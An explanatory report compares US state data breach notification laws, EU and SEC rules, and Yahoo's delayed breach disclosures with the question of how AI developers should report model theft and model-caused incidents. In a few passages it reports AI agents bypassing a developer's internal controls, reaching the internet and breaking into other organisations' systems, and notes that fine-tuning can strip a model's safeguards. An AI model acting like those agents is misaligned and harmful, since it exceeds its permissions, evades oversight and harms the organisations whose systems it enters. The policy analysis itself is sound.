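# Data breach notification laws, Yahoo's late disclosures and the mandatory reporting of AI model incidents

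## What breach notification is and why AI incidents raise the same question

A breach notification law requires an organisation to tell people, and often a public authority such as the state attorney general, when someone has taken or exposed their personal data. All 50 US states have one. There is no comprehensive federal law, though federal rules cover some industries, including health care and finance. The state laws grew out of concern about identity theft, in which a criminal opens accounts or borrows money in another person's name.

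In 2026 a similar question arose about AI developers. If an outsider steals a model, or a model breaks into someone else's computers, whom must the developer tell, and how soon? In their Reuters explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, Merken and Scarcella (2026) found no broad US requirement to disclose dangerous model behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. There are still few AI cases from which to judge how promptly developers will report, but breach notification has a record of more than twenty years, including Yahoo's disclosure of its 2013 and 2014 breaches years after they happened.

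### Two reasons for requiring notice

The first reason is that people can protect themselves only if they know they are at risk. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2021), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, call this the "right to know" and list what a notified person can do: alert the bank, close unused accounts, or freeze a credit report, which keeps lenders from checking it and so from opening new accounts. The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1386* (2002), the first state breach notification law, cite the attorney general's view that victims of identity theft must act quickly to limit the damage.

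The second reason is publicity, or "sunlight as a disinfectant". A company that has to announce a breach pays for letters, call centres and credit monitoring, and may lose customers. Legislators hoped that the prospect of these costs would push companies to improve security, even if they had never had a breach. *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) sorts the provisions of the state laws by the same two functions.

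Delay weakens breach notification as a way to protect victims more than as a way to encourage companies to invest in security. A notice that arrives after the thief has used the data is little help to the victim, but it can still embarrass the company. A company that expects to disclose a breach eventually, even late, therefore has some reason to invest in security.

Neither reason persuaded everyone. Romanosky and colleagues quote the law professor Fred Cate, who argued that notices are too little if breaches do real harm, because they shift the burden to the victim, and a needless expense if breaches do no harm. Cate also warned that people who receive too many notices may stop reading them.

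Notices also give police, researchers and lawmakers evidence of what goes wrong and where. Of the arguments for notification, this one applies most directly to AI. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommended a system for reporting harmful events, arguing that even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent all of them.

### How the state laws began and spread

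California's breach notification law began as an afterthought to a planned bill on website privacy policies. Joseph Simitian, who was a first-term member of the State Assembly at the time, told the story in *Security Breach Notification Six Years Later* (Berkeley Technology Law Journal, 2009). In February 2002, less than 48 hours before the deadline for new bills, he asked two privacy lawyers whether the bill needed anything else. One suggested notice of security breaches but conceded that it was a long shot. The other thought it might at least serve as a bargaining chip. The bill passed the Assembly with 41 votes, the minimum needed in a house of 80.

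On 5 April 2002 intruders entered a database at the Teale Data Center, a state facility. The database held names, Social Security numbers and payroll information for about 265,000 state employees, including all 120 members of the legislature. Staff discovered the intrusion on 7 May, and the state told the employees on 21 May.

Skinner (2003) reports in *California's Database Breach Notification Security Act* that staff came across the intrusion during routine maintenance, and that the police task force that took over the case told the data centre not to report the breach during the investigation. At least some of the silence after 7 May therefore had official backing. Skinner also quotes a legislative committee's comment from June 2002 that such events often went unreported because companies' and agencies' fears of embarrassment and lost business outweighed the need to tell the people affected.

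Senator Steve Peace held a hearing on the breach that month. Peace and Simitian then put the same text into two existing bills. The governor approved Peace's bill, SB 1386, on 25 September 2002, and it took effect on 1 July 2003.

SB 1386 applies to state agencies and to anyone who does business in California and owns or licenses computerised personal information. They must notify a resident if they know or reasonably believe that an unauthorised person has acquired the resident's unencrypted personal information. The law defines personal information as a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, or an account number with the code needed to access the account. This definition does not cover a company's own secrets. Notice must go out "in the most expedient time possible and without unreasonable delay", but the law sets no deadline in days, and police can ask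 for a delay.

The duty depends on where the customer lives, so a retailer in Oregon with Californian customers had to comply too. Simitian hoped the law would prompt other states to act, and it did. Romanosky and colleagues count 45 states with such laws by the end of 2009. The last two states to act were South Dakota, on 21 March 2018, and Alabama, on 28 March, according to the law firm McDonald Hopkins' *50 out of 50*.

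### Model weights and why nobody can recall them

The most valuable thing an intruder can take from an AI developer is usually a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids that expense and, according to RAND, needs only the model's architecture, which is the structure the numbers fit into, and enough computing power to run the model. It may be possible to infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the running cost for models of that time at less than half a cent for roughly 750 words.

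The thief can also remove the developer's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) cites research in which fine-tuning (a short course of further training) on relatively few examples removed a model's safeguards and left its capabilities intact.

Model compromise is a wider term than theft, covering unauthorised access to a model or its weights, altering them, and copying them. An intruder who alters a model can endanger everyone who uses it. A developer who notices the change can restore a clean version, but has no similar way to undo copying.

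A stolen password is useful only while the system it opens still accepts it, so the owner can make it useless by changing it. A Social Security number is harder to replace, but a credit freeze can block its most common misuse, because the thief still needs a lender's approval. A thief who steals model weights, however, can run them on their own machines without approval from any bank, website or developer, and can pass on copies.

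According to RAND, at least one leading model, and perhaps a second, had leaked and could not be recovered by 2024. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) records no publicly documented case of confirmed model theft as of December 2025.

This weakens the first reason for notification, at least in its original form. People who learned that a model's weights had been stolen could not protect themselves by closing an account. Governments and other developers could act on the news, since governments might trace the copy or prepare for its misuse, and other developers might be facing the same intruder. Notice to a regulator therefore matters more than notice to individuals. The second reason still holds and may even be stronger, because security before the theft is the only complete protection.

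### Theft of a model and harm caused by a model

A model-caused incident is an event in which an AI model itself harms an outside party or enters its systems without permission. Most AI cases that became public in 2026 are of this kind. Merken and Scarcella describe two. In July OpenAI said that AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers with some independence) had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) describes a third case, in which an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health system and OpenAI took nearly three months to disclose it.

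The original case for breach notification fits much better when a model breaks into another organisation than when someone steals a model's weights. The organisation that was broken into can use a prompt warning to change its passwords, close the hole and check what left its systems. The developer was running the model and may hold logs of what it did. When weights are stolen, the developer is itself the victim and the intruder is trying to hide.

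Breach notification laws fit poorly when an AI model breaks into another organisation's systems. California's SB 1386 places the duty to notify on whoever owns, licenses or maintains the data, which here means the organisation that the model entered. The drafters had no reason to require intruders to report their own break-ins. But when the intruder is a company's AI agent, the company may know about the intrusion well before the victim does, and a law like SB 1386 doesn't require the company to disclose it unless the company also owns, licenses or maintains the data.

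A second mismatch is in the trigger, the event that makes a report compulsory. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) points out that a reporting channel borrowed from another field keeps that field's trigger, so a severe AI incident may not have to be reported if it involves no personal data breach, service outage or suspicious transaction. Some newer laws are specific to AI. California's SB 53 of 2025 uses a single term, "critical safety incident", for certain thefts of model weights and certain failures of control. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares this definition with those used elsewhere.

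### Three delays, and reports that leave things out

Detection delay is the time from an incident to the organisation's discovery of it. Reporting delay is the time from discovery to the first report to a regulator or an affected party, and publication delay is the time from discovery to the first public account. Even a prompt report can be a partial disclosure, which omits or understates the number of people affected, the data taken, the cause or the dates. Yahoo's first figure for its larger breach, for example, was too low.

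An invented case shows how the measures come apart. Suppose an intruder copies a developer's weights on day 0.

| Day | Event | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | An intruder copies the weights | |
| 60 | The developer's security team discovers the copying | Detection delay: 60 days |
| 70 | The developer reports "unauthorised access" to a regulator and omits the copying | Reporting delay: 10 days, with partial disclosure |
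| 150 | The developer publishes its first account | Publication delay: 90 days |
| 200 | The developer tells the regulator that the intruder copied the weights | Correction: 130 days after the first report |

This developer would have met a legal deadline of 15 days from discovery. But the public would still have waited 150 days from the theft, and the regulator would have waited 200 days for the most important fact.

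In the Teale case, the detection delay was 32 days and the reporting delay was 14. Only the total of 46 days mattered to a state employee with a stolen Social Security number, but forecasting delays requires looking at the two separately because they have different causes. Detection depends on logging, monitoring and the intruder's skill. Automated monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Reporting depends more on lawyers, investigators, fear of embarrassment and any legal deadline.

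Skinner noted in 2003 that a duty to notify that begins only when a company discovers a breach gives the company some reason not to look for one. SB 1386 did not require anyone to monitor their systems.

Public records often don't separate the time an organization took to discover a breach from the time it then took to report it. The California Attorney General's list of breaches has columns for the date of the breach and the date of the report, but none for the date of discovery. One entry, for Kaiser Foundation Health Plan, gives a breach on 16 May 2013 and a report on 11 September, 118 days later. Those dates don't show how much of that time passed before Kaiser discovered the breach.

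Of the three delays, this record seems most likely to predict how long AI developers will take to report an incident. The motives that the California committee described in 2002 apply to an AI company as much as to a bank, and so do police requests for silence. The record is a less certain guide to detection. Frontier models' weights can fill terabytes, which RAND expects to make unauthorised copying easier to monitor or prevent than it would be for a small file, and in a model-caused incident the evidence may already be in the developer's own logs. Publication may also differ. A company that writes to a million customers has in effect made the breach public, whereas a developer can report a stolen model to a single government office and the public may hear nothing for months.

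## What state breach laws require: triggers, deadlines and notice to regulators

Twenty-two states now set a deadline in days for telling residents about a breach. The other 28 require notice "without unreasonable delay" or use similar words. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Data Breach Notification Laws* (2026), which covers statutes enacted by 1 January 2026, counts 20 states with deadlines, five at 30 days, ten at 45 and five at 60. The International Association of Privacy Professionals' *US State Breach Notification Chart* shows two more, Maine at 30 days and Maryland at 45.

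New York and California recently adopted 30-day deadlines, which are among the shortest. New York adopted its deadline in December 2024. California's 2002 law set no number of days, but SB 446, which took effect on 1 January 2026, set the new deadline. Further bills failed in Connecticut, Hawaii and Oklahoma in 2026. In May, Workplace Privacy Report's *Proposed state laws for breach notification could reshape incident response plans* (2026) listed two bills still pending, in New Jersey and New York. They concern the form of the notice and free services for victims, and would not change the deadlines.

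Five states show how much the laws differ. GovBuddy's *SB 446* (2025) reproduces section 1798.82 of California's Civil Code as amended. The New York State Senate's *Notification; person without valid authorization has acquired private information* (2025) contains the current New York text, and the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* contains the Texas text. The Florida Senate's *Security of confidential personal information* (2022) gives the same deadlines for that state as the IAPP's 2026 chart. The chart also covers Illinois, which has no deadline in days.

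| State | Trigger | Notice to residents | Grounds for taking longer | Regulator notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Acquisition of data | 30 days from discovery or notification | Police request; establishing the scope; restoring systems | Attorney general, if more than 500 residents; within 15 days of notifying them |
| New York | Access or acquisition | 30 days from discovery | Police request | Attorney general, Department of State and State Police, for any number; no separate deadline |
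| Florida | Access | 30 days from determination or reason to believe | Police request; 15 more days for good cause | Department of Legal Affairs, if 500 or more residents; 30 days |
| Texas | Acquisition | 60 days from determination | Police request; establishing the scope; restoring systems | Attorney general, if at least 250 residents; 30 days from determination |
| Illinois | Acquisition | "Without unreasonable delay" | Police request; establishing the scope; restoring systems | Attorney general, if more than 500 residents; no later than notice to residents |

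### Which data and which intrusions count

A breach requires notice only if it involves a type of data listed in the statute. California's list has grown since 2002 and now also includes, when combined with a name, medical and health insurance information, genetic data, biometric data such as fingerprints, and records from automatic licence plate readers. A username or email address counts without a name if the thief also has the password. New York and Florida cover logins similarly. Texas does not list them, but it includes any information that identifies a person and relates to their health, their care or payment for that care.

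Digital Watch's *IAPP updates US state breach notification resource as legal differences persist* reports that many state laws leave browsing history, IP addresses and purchasing records off their lists of data that trigger notice. The lists in California, New York, Florida and Texas don't include model weights. The theft of a file of chatbot conversations would require notice only if the file contained a listed item, such as a named user's medical history.

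States also differ on whether a breach requires access to data, acquisition of it, or both. An intruder who opens a database has accessed the data, and one who copies it has also acquired the data. Access is enough in New York and Florida. California, Texas and Illinois require acquisition, though a reasonable belief that someone acquired the data is enough in California and Texas. Ohio and Pennsylvania require both. Under New York's statute, a company may consider signs that an intruder viewed, used or altered the information as evidence of access, and a download, a missing laptop or a fraudulent account as evidence of acquisition.

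Suppose a company's logs show that an intruder opened a customer database, but not whether the intruder copied anything. The company must notify the New Yorkers in the database. It must also notify the Californians if it reasonably believes that the intruder copied their data, but the poorer its logs, the easier it is to decide that it has no reasonable basis for believing this. Skinner complained in 2003 that a duty beginning with discovery gives companies a reason not to look for intrusions. The complaint therefore also applies to finding out what an intruder did.

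A trigger based on access also suits model-caused incidents better than one based on acquisition. If an AI agent read or altered personal records on someone else's system without copying them, the incident could meet New York's definition of a breach but probably not California's.

### Harm tests and encryption

About 30 state laws excuse a company from notifying residents if the breach is unlikely to harm them, according to Digital Watch's account of the IAPP analysis. California, Texas, Illinois and Massachusetts have no such exception. Florida allows it only if the company, after investigating and consulting law enforcement, reasonably concludes that the breach has not led and probably will not lead to identity theft or other financial harm. The company must keep that conclusion in writing for five years and send it to the Department of Legal Affairs within 30 days.

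New York's exception is much narrower. It covers only inadvertent disclosure by someone who had authority to see the data, so a company can't use it after a theft by an outsider. If the incident affects more than 500 New Yorkers, the company must send the attorney general its written reasoning within ten days.

In all these states the company applies the test to its own breach, but the statutes differ on what it must do when it doesn't know the answer. Kentucky requires notice only if the breach has caused identity theft or fraud, or the company reasonably believes that it has or will, so a company with no evidence either way can stay silent. In New Hampshire, a company that cannot determine whether misuse is likely should notify. Indiana's test covers what the company should have known as well as what it knew, which makes it harder for a company to benefit from a careless investigation.

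Digital Watch also reports that encryption exemptions appear across the state laws. Encrypted data is of little use to a thief without the key needed to read it, so the exemption ends if the thief has the key too. In California, it ends only if the company also reasonably believes that the stolen key could make the data readable. California's statute doesn't name a particular encryption standard and requires only a method "generally accepted in the field of information security".

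The exemption makes sense for personal data and gives companies a reason to encrypt. It would be harder to apply to model weights. A developer can encrypt weights in storage but ordinarily has to decrypt them to run the model, so an intruder on the machines running it may find them unencrypted.

### What starts the count

In California and New York, the notice deadline runs from discovery of the breach. In Texas, it runs from the date the company "determines that the breach occurred". In Florida, it runs from the determination of a breach or from "reason to believe" that one occurred, which most naturally means whichever comes first. None of the four statutes defines discovery or determination.

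In some states the notice period begins even later. Maine's 30 days begin once the company knows of the breach and has identified its scope. Rhode Island's 45 days begin once the company has confirmed the breach and can gather the information the notice must contain. In Alabama, a company that finds its own breach has 45 days from when it has determined both that a breach occurred and that substantial harm is reasonably likely.

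When a notice deadline starts can matter more than how long it is. An investigation usually begins with something ambiguous, such as an odd login or a large transfer at night, and weeks may pass before anyone is sure what it meant. If the deadline runs from the day the company determines that a breach occurred, those weeks don't count toward it. A company that spends 30 days confirming a breach can therefore notify Texans 90 days after it began investigating and still meet the state's 60-day deadline.

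Many companies keep customer data on systems run by vendors, and the vendor is then often the first to notice a breach. California and Texas require the vendor to tell the data's owner immediately. Florida gives the vendor ten days, and the owner then has 30 days to notify residents, who may therefore wait 40 days from the vendor's discovery without anyone missing a deadline.

New York requires a vendor to notify the data's owner immediately, and in any case within 30 days. The owner must notify residents within 30 days "after the breach has been discovered", but the law doesn't specify whose discovery counts. If the vendor's counts, a vendor that used its full 30 days would leave the owner no time. If only the owner's counts, residents could wait 60 days. California avoids some of this uncertainty because its 30 days run from "discovery or notification", and a vendor's message is a notification.

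AI developers depend on vendors in a similar way. Many run their models on computers rented from a cloud company, which may see signs of an intrusion before the developer does.

### What stops it

All five states in the table allow delay when police say that notice would interfere with a criminal investigation. Florida and Illinois require police to make the request in writing, and Florida also requires them to specify the period of delay. The breach statutes of California, New York and Texas require neither a written request nor an end date. In California, the company must state in its notice whether a police investigation delayed the notice, if it can determine this at the time.

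The exception for establishing the scope of a breach and restoring systems gives companies more freedom to delay notice, because no outside body has to agree. California, Texas and Illinois all have it, and none sets a maximum length for the delay. In California, SB 446 allows a company to go beyond the new 30-day deadline "as necessary to determine the scope of the breach" and to restore the system's integrity. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, which supported the bill, calls the deadline "firm", but the exception makes it less so. An earlier version of the bill already contained this exception, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

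A company can often find a reason to keep investigating. Forensic specialists may need weeks to review the logs, and finding one compromised server may lead them to others. The exception covers only what is necessary, so a company that waited after finishing its investigation would be breaking the law. But an outsider would need to know a good deal about the investigation to tell whether it had finished.

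The text of a New York Assembly bill, published by the State Senate, removes the allowance for time to determine the scope of a breach and restore the system, and adds a 30-day limit for notifying the people affected. The current statute allows an extension only for the needs of law enforcement. A company still investigating on day 30 must therefore notify the people it already knows were affected.

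Other states have found intermediate solutions:

- Florida lets a company take the investigation into account, but only within the 30 days. To gain 15 more days for the notice to residents, the company must give the Department of Legal Affairs good cause in writing.
- Louisiana requires a company that will miss the 60 days to send the attorney general its reasons in writing before they run out. The attorney general must then allow a reasonable extension.
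- Massachusetts sets no number of days, but a company there cannot delay notice on the ground that it has yet to establish how many residents the breach affected. When it learns more, it must send a further notice.

Massachusetts is stricter than California on this point, even though Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts California among the states with a deadline and Massachusetts among those without one. The count of 22 states is therefore a rough guide to how fast the laws require companies to act.

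### What regulators receive

Of the 50 states and the District of Columbia, 36 require notice to the attorney general or another state agency, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The IAPP counts 34 state laws that require notice to the attorney general in particular. Ohio and Tennessee give companies 45 days to tell residents but do not require them to tell the attorney general.

States also differ on whom companies must notify first. Maryland and New Hampshire require companies to notify the attorney general before residents, and New Jersey requires them to notify the State Police first. Vermont gives companies 14 business days from discovery to notify the attorney general, unless they notify residents sooner, and 45 days to notify residents. Texas allows 30 days for the attorney general and 60 for residents. In California, companies notify residents first, and the attorney general's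 copy is due 15 days later, when the press may already have reported the breach.

Some state laws require a company to notify a regulator first and the people affected later. The early notice burdens the company less than a public announcement does, and the company can send it before compiling a mailing list. These two-stage laws are the closest parallel in state breach law to a report about stolen model weights.

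The required contents of the notices also vary. A notice in Texas must describe the breach in detail and state how many residents were affected, how many have already been notified, what the company has done or plans to do in response, and whether law enforcement is investigating. Florida requires a synopsis of events and the number of people affected, and the state can demand police reports, incident reports and computer forensic reports. New York requires the approximate number of people affected and a copy of the notice sent to them. California requires only a sample copy of the letter to residents, which need not give the number affected.

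None of these four statutes requires a notice to include the date the breach was discovered. California's letter must give the date of the notice and, if the company can determine it, the actual or estimated date of the breach. The California Attorney General's public list has no discovery dates because the letters don't have to include them.

The four statutes also do not expressly require a company to correct its first notice. Florida permits supplementary information "at any time", and Texas requires the number of residents affected as of the time of the report. A company whose first figure was far too low may have other legal reasons to correct it, and it must notify any further victims it identifies. But in states without a rule like Massachusetts's, the regulator's record can remain incomplete.

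### Publication and penalties

Only 21 states put their breach notices on a public, searchable website, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. The Texas attorney general must add each notice to a public list within 30 days, and removes it after a year unless the company has reported another breach. Florida keeps what it receives confidential while an investigation is active, and afterwards still withholds forensic reports, trade secrets and anything that would reveal weaknesses in the company's security. An AI developer would probably expect similar protection before it reported how someone stole its model weights.

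Penalties for late notice are capped at low amounts. In Texas, a company that fails to take reasonable steps to notify people owes up to $100 per person per day, to a maximum of $250,000 per breach. A company that owes notice to 2,500 people can reach that maximum on the first day, after which further delay does not increase the penalty under this provision. The state can also seek between $2,000 and $50,000 for each violation of the same chapter of the law.

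New York's civil penalty for knowing or reckless violations is the greater of $5,000 or up to $20 for each missing notification, with the per-notification total capped at $250,000. A court can also award affected people their actual losses.

Florida fines a company $1,000 a day for the first 30 days that notice is late, then $50,000 for each further period of 30 days or part of one. Notice that is 90 days late would cost $130,000, and 180 days late would cost $280,000. Beyond 180 days, the maximum is $500,000, no matter how late the notice is. The penalty applies per breach, however many people were affected.

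These amounts are small for a large company, and for a very large breach they barely depend on how late the notice is. Private lawsuits may cost more. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse counts 24 jurisdictions that let individuals sue over notification failures, including California and Illinois. Florida's statute creates no such right.

New York's attorney general has three years to sue after learning of the violation or receiving the company's notice, whichever comes first. The attorney general cannot sue more than six years after the company discovered the breach, unless the company "took steps to hide the breach". The statute does not specify whether silence alone counts as such a step.

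### One breach in four states

Suppose that on Monday 1 March 2027 a company's security staff find an intruder in a database of names and unencrypted Social security numbers for 10,000 residents each of California, New York, Florida and Texas. In the first version, the staff learn from the logs that day that the intruder copied the records. In the second, they can see on 1 March only that the intruder opened the database, have no good reason to suspect copying, and confirm on 31 March that the records were copied. In both, the company uses no extensions and sends every notice on the last permitted day.

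| Notice | Copying known on 1 March | Copying established on 31 March |
|---|---|---|
| California, residents | 31 March | 30 April |
| California, attorney general | 15 April | 15 May |
| New York, residents | 31 March | 31 March |
| New York, state agencies | No separate date | No separate date |
| Florida, residents | 31 March | 31 March |
| Florida, Department of Legal Affairs | 31 March | 31 March |
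| Texas, residents | 30 April | 30 May |
| Texas, attorney general | 31 March | 30 April |

The dates for New York and Florida stay the same because access alone triggers the duty to notify there, and the company knew of the access on 1 March. The dates for California and Texas move by a month because both states require acquisition. However, California's attorney general could argue that anyone who finds an intruder in a database of Social Security numbers should reasonably believe that the intruder copied it, in which case the letters there would still have been due on 31 March.

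With good cause, the company could extend its deadline for notifying Florida residents to 15 April. In California and Texas, it could argue that it was still determining the scope of the breach, and it would then have no fixed deadline. If the database also included people in Illinois, their notice would have no due date in either version.

In practice, the strictest state's deadline may determine when a company notifies people in every state. Once 10,000 New Yorkers have received letters on 31 March, the company gains little by making Texans wait until the end of May, and may look bad if it does. If the breach affected only Texans, the company would not have this reason to notify them earlier.

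### The EU's 72 hours and the SEC's four business days

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation sets a much shorter deadline. Under Article 33, an organisation must notify its data protection authority of a personal data breach without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. No notice is required if the breach is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. An organisation that takes longer must give its reasons, and it may supply information in phases. It must separately tell the affected people without undue delay, but only if the risk to them is high.

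The EU can set a deadline of three days because the first report may be incomplete, and the organisation can send further details as it investigates. The three days start when the organisation becomes aware of the breach, which is a matter of judgement. Under guidelines from the European Data Protection Board, an organisation is aware once it is reasonably certain that a security incident has compromised personal data, so it has time for a short investigation first.

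The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, adopted a different kind of rule in 2023. Merken and Scarcella explain that a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material. Information is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must disclose the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the company's finances.

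The SEC's rule applies whether or not personal data is involved, so the theft of a listed developer's model weights could fall under it. The disclosure is public from the start, but the four-day deadline runs from the company's decision that the incident is material. The company must make that decision "without unreasonable delay" after discovery. California and New York have supplemented or replaced similar wording with a fixed number of days.

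In the example above, the EU's 72 hours would end on 4 March if the company was aware of the breach on 1 March. A listed company that judged the breach material on 1 March would have to publish by Friday 5 March. If it did so on 31 March, it would have until 6 April, 36 days after its staff found the intruder. Either way, it could say it had disclosed the breach within four business days. If it decided that the breach was not material, it would never have to publish under this rule.

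The count toward the deadline can start late without anyone lying. Lawyers advise waiting for the forensic report, the forensic team asks for another week, and the executives who have to make the decision meet once the report is ready. Each of these steps may be reasonable. A company that wants to delay can take the same steps more slowly, and outsiders will find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

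A company has less room to delay notice when the deadline does not depend on its own conclusion that a breach occurred. Florida's 30 days can start when the company has "reason to believe" there was a breach, so the state's Department of Legal Affairs can argue that they began with an early alert, whatever date the company gives for its determination. The department needs the company's internal records to make that argument, and Florida's statute requires the company to provide its incident and forensic reports on request.

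## What Yahoo knew and when it disclosed

Yahoo, a web company that offered free email, said in July 2016 that it had more than a billion monthly users. Between 2013 and 2016, intruders copied its user records twice and forged cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website. Yahoo disclosed both thefts and the forgery within twelve weeks in late 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon, a telecommunications company.

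Most of the dates below come from two documents. Yahoo's *Form 10-K* is the annual report it filed on 1 March 2017. The *Amended Order Denying Motion for Preliminary Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2019) is a ruling by the US District Court for the Northern District of California in the users' lawsuit against Yahoo.

| | August 2013 theft | Late-2014 theft | Forged cookies |
|---|---|---|---|
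| Accounts affected | 3 billion | About 500 million | About 32 million |
| Intrusion | August 2013 | December 2014, according to the SEC | 2015 and 2016 |
| Yahoo's first knowledge | November 2016, by its own account | Within days | As it happened, for at least some of the activity |
| First public disclosure | 14 December 2016 | 22 September 2016 | 9 November 2016 |
| Later correction | 3 October 2017: 3 billion accounts, not 1 billion | November 2016 and March 2017: Yahoo had known since 2014 | March 2017: the security team had known at the time |
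| Detection delay | About 39 months | Days | Little or none for the activity it knew about |
| Publication delay | 2 to 6 weeks | About 21 months | 10 to 22 months for cookies forged in 2015 |

When the SEC (2018) announced its penalty against Yahoo, it said the company took more than two years to disclose the 2014 theft. But the SEC also dated the intrusion to December 2014, about 21 months before Yahoo disclosed it.

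Yahoo had already consulted law enforcement and notified 26 users whom the intruder had specifically targeted in late 2014. A study that recorded only the date of a company's first report could therefore count this case as prompt, even though those users held roughly one in 19 million of the stolen accounts.

Sources disagree about when Yahoo notified the victims of the forged cookies. In its *Notice of Data Breach*, a set of documents from 14 December 2016 on the California Attorney General's website, Yahoo included the text of emails to these users and said it was already notifying them. According to the users' lawsuit, Yahoo had drafted the notices by 15 December but did not begin sending them until February 2017.

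### The 2014 theft: known inside the company

According to the SEC, Yahoo's security team learned within days of the 2014 breach that Russian hackers had stolen the usernames, email addresses, phone numbers, birthdates, encrypted passwords, and security questions and answers of hundreds of millions of users. The team called these data the company's "crown jewels". Members of senior management and the legal department were told about the breach. The law firm Willkie writes in its summary of the SEC's order, *SEC Fines Yahoo $35 Million for Failure to Disclose 2014 Data Breach* (2018), that the security team reported it to them immediately.

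For nearly two years afterwards, Yahoo's quarterly and annual reports described data breaches only as a risk it faced. Yahoo did not share what it knew with its auditors or outside lawyers, who could have advised it on whether to disclose. According to Willkie, Yahoo falsely stated in its July 2016 agreement with Verizon that it was unaware of any material security breach. It repeated the assurance in a filing on 9 September, 13 days before it announced the theft.

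That announcement was also partial, because Yahoo said it had learned of the theft through a "recent investigation". In another filing on 9 November, it admitted that it had identified a state-sponsored intruder in its network in late 2014 (Hackett, 2016, *Yahoo Knew About the Breach in 2014*). Yahoo gave a fuller account in its annual report of 1 March 2017, 160 days after the first announcement.

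The annual report summarised an investigation by an independent committee of Yahoo's board. The committee found that by December 2014 the security team understood that the attacker had taken copies of backup files from the user database. Senior executives and lawyers knew that a state-sponsored intruder had opened some accounts by exploiting Yahoo's account management tool. But the committee found it unclear how much of the evidence of copying had reached anyone outside the security team. It concluded that the legal team had enough information to justify substantial further inquiry but did not pursue it sufficiently. It found that nobody had adequately informed the full board, but did not find that anyone had intentionally suppressed information.

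Neither account comes from a trial. One comes from a committee of the board whose own knowledge was in question, and the other from an SEC settlement order whose findings Yahoo neither admitted nor denied. According to both, the security team knew about the theft in December 2014. They leave some doubt about whether the lawyers knew that the intruder had copied the database or only that he or she had opened some user accounts. Under a law such as California's, which requires notice when someone acquires data, the duty to notify depends on this fact.

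The users' lawyers alleged that Yahoo had made "a conscious and deliberate decision" not to alert its customers, and they pointed to the sale. Yahoo reportedly wanted offers by 19 April 2016, and news of a huge theft could have lowered them. This gives Yahoo a motive for silence in 2016 but does not explain its silence in 2015. By the time offers were due, Yahoo had said nothing for about 16 months. The SEC charged Yahoo with a form of fraud that requires only negligence, not intent.

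A delay of this length can therefore arise without a plan to hide anything. The security staff see that an intruder has copied a database. The executives hear about a foreign intruder in a small number of accounts and respond by warning 26 people. The lawyers don't ask what else the intruder took, and the people who write the company's reports reuse last year's paragraph about the risk of a breach. After a few months, disclosure also becomes more awkward because the company would have to explain the delay.

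At an AI developer, too, the engineers who read logs are separate from the lawyers who decide what to report. If the engineers see a large transfer of model weights but the lawyers hear only of "unauthorised access", the developer could stay silent, as Yahoo did.

But one case cannot show how often companies disclose breaches late or how long they usually wait. Yahoo attracted several investigations because the breaches were enormous, the disclosure was very late and a buyer was about to pay nearly $5 billion for the business, so its 21 months would be a poor estimate of a typical delay. It is not an upper limit either, because a company that never discloses a breach leaves no delay to measure.

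The lawsuit alleged that in August 2016 a hacker offered information from 200 million Yahoo accounts for sale on the dark web, a part of the internet that requires special software to reach. It also alleged that a group in eastern Europe sold copies of the database to three buyers for $300,000 each. Yahoo acknowledged in court that it had bought data on the dark web itself but disputed that the sellers had found several buyers.

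One plaintiff, Paul Dugas, had used four Yahoo accounts for banking, investments and other business. In April 2016 he found that someone had already filed a tax return under his Social Security number. No one has proved that the thief got the number from Yahoo. But Yahoo's security team had known of the breach for more than a year, and the company had not given Dugas a warning that might have led him to take precautions.

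### The forged cookies

Normally, a website's server creates a cookie after a user enters the right password, and the user's browser sends it back on later visits. An intruder who can forge a valid cookie can enter the account without the password. Yahoo believed that someone had accessed its proprietary code and learned from it how to forge cookies. According to the lawsuit, a forged cookie could keep the intruder logged in for weeks or indefinitely.

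The board committee found that the security team knew about cookie forging in 2015 and 2016 by the attacker behind the 2014 theft. Yahoo attributed only some of the forging to that attacker, so the finding does not establish that the team knew about all 32 million accounts. The plaintiffs alleged that the hackers used data from the 2014 theft to choose or enter the later accounts. If so, a proper investigation in early 2015 might have prevented some of these intrusions, in addition to allowing Yahoo to warn the earlier victims.

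### The 2013 theft: undetected for three years

The August 2013 theft had the longest delay, about 40 months from the theft to the announcement. Yahoo says it learned of the theft in November 2016, when law enforcement officers gave it files that a third party claimed were Yahoo user data. Outside experts confirmed that the files appeared genuine. Yahoo announced the theft on 14 December, between two and six weeks after receiving the files. By Yahoo's account, almost all of the delay came before it knew about the theft.

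Yahoo's account warrants caution because less than three months earlier the company had given a misleading date for when it learned of the 2014 theft. The plaintiffs argued that Yahoo had probably known about the 2013 theft for one to three years, but they offered no direct evidence of earlier discovery. The board committee's findings of early knowledge concern only the 2014 theft and related incidents.

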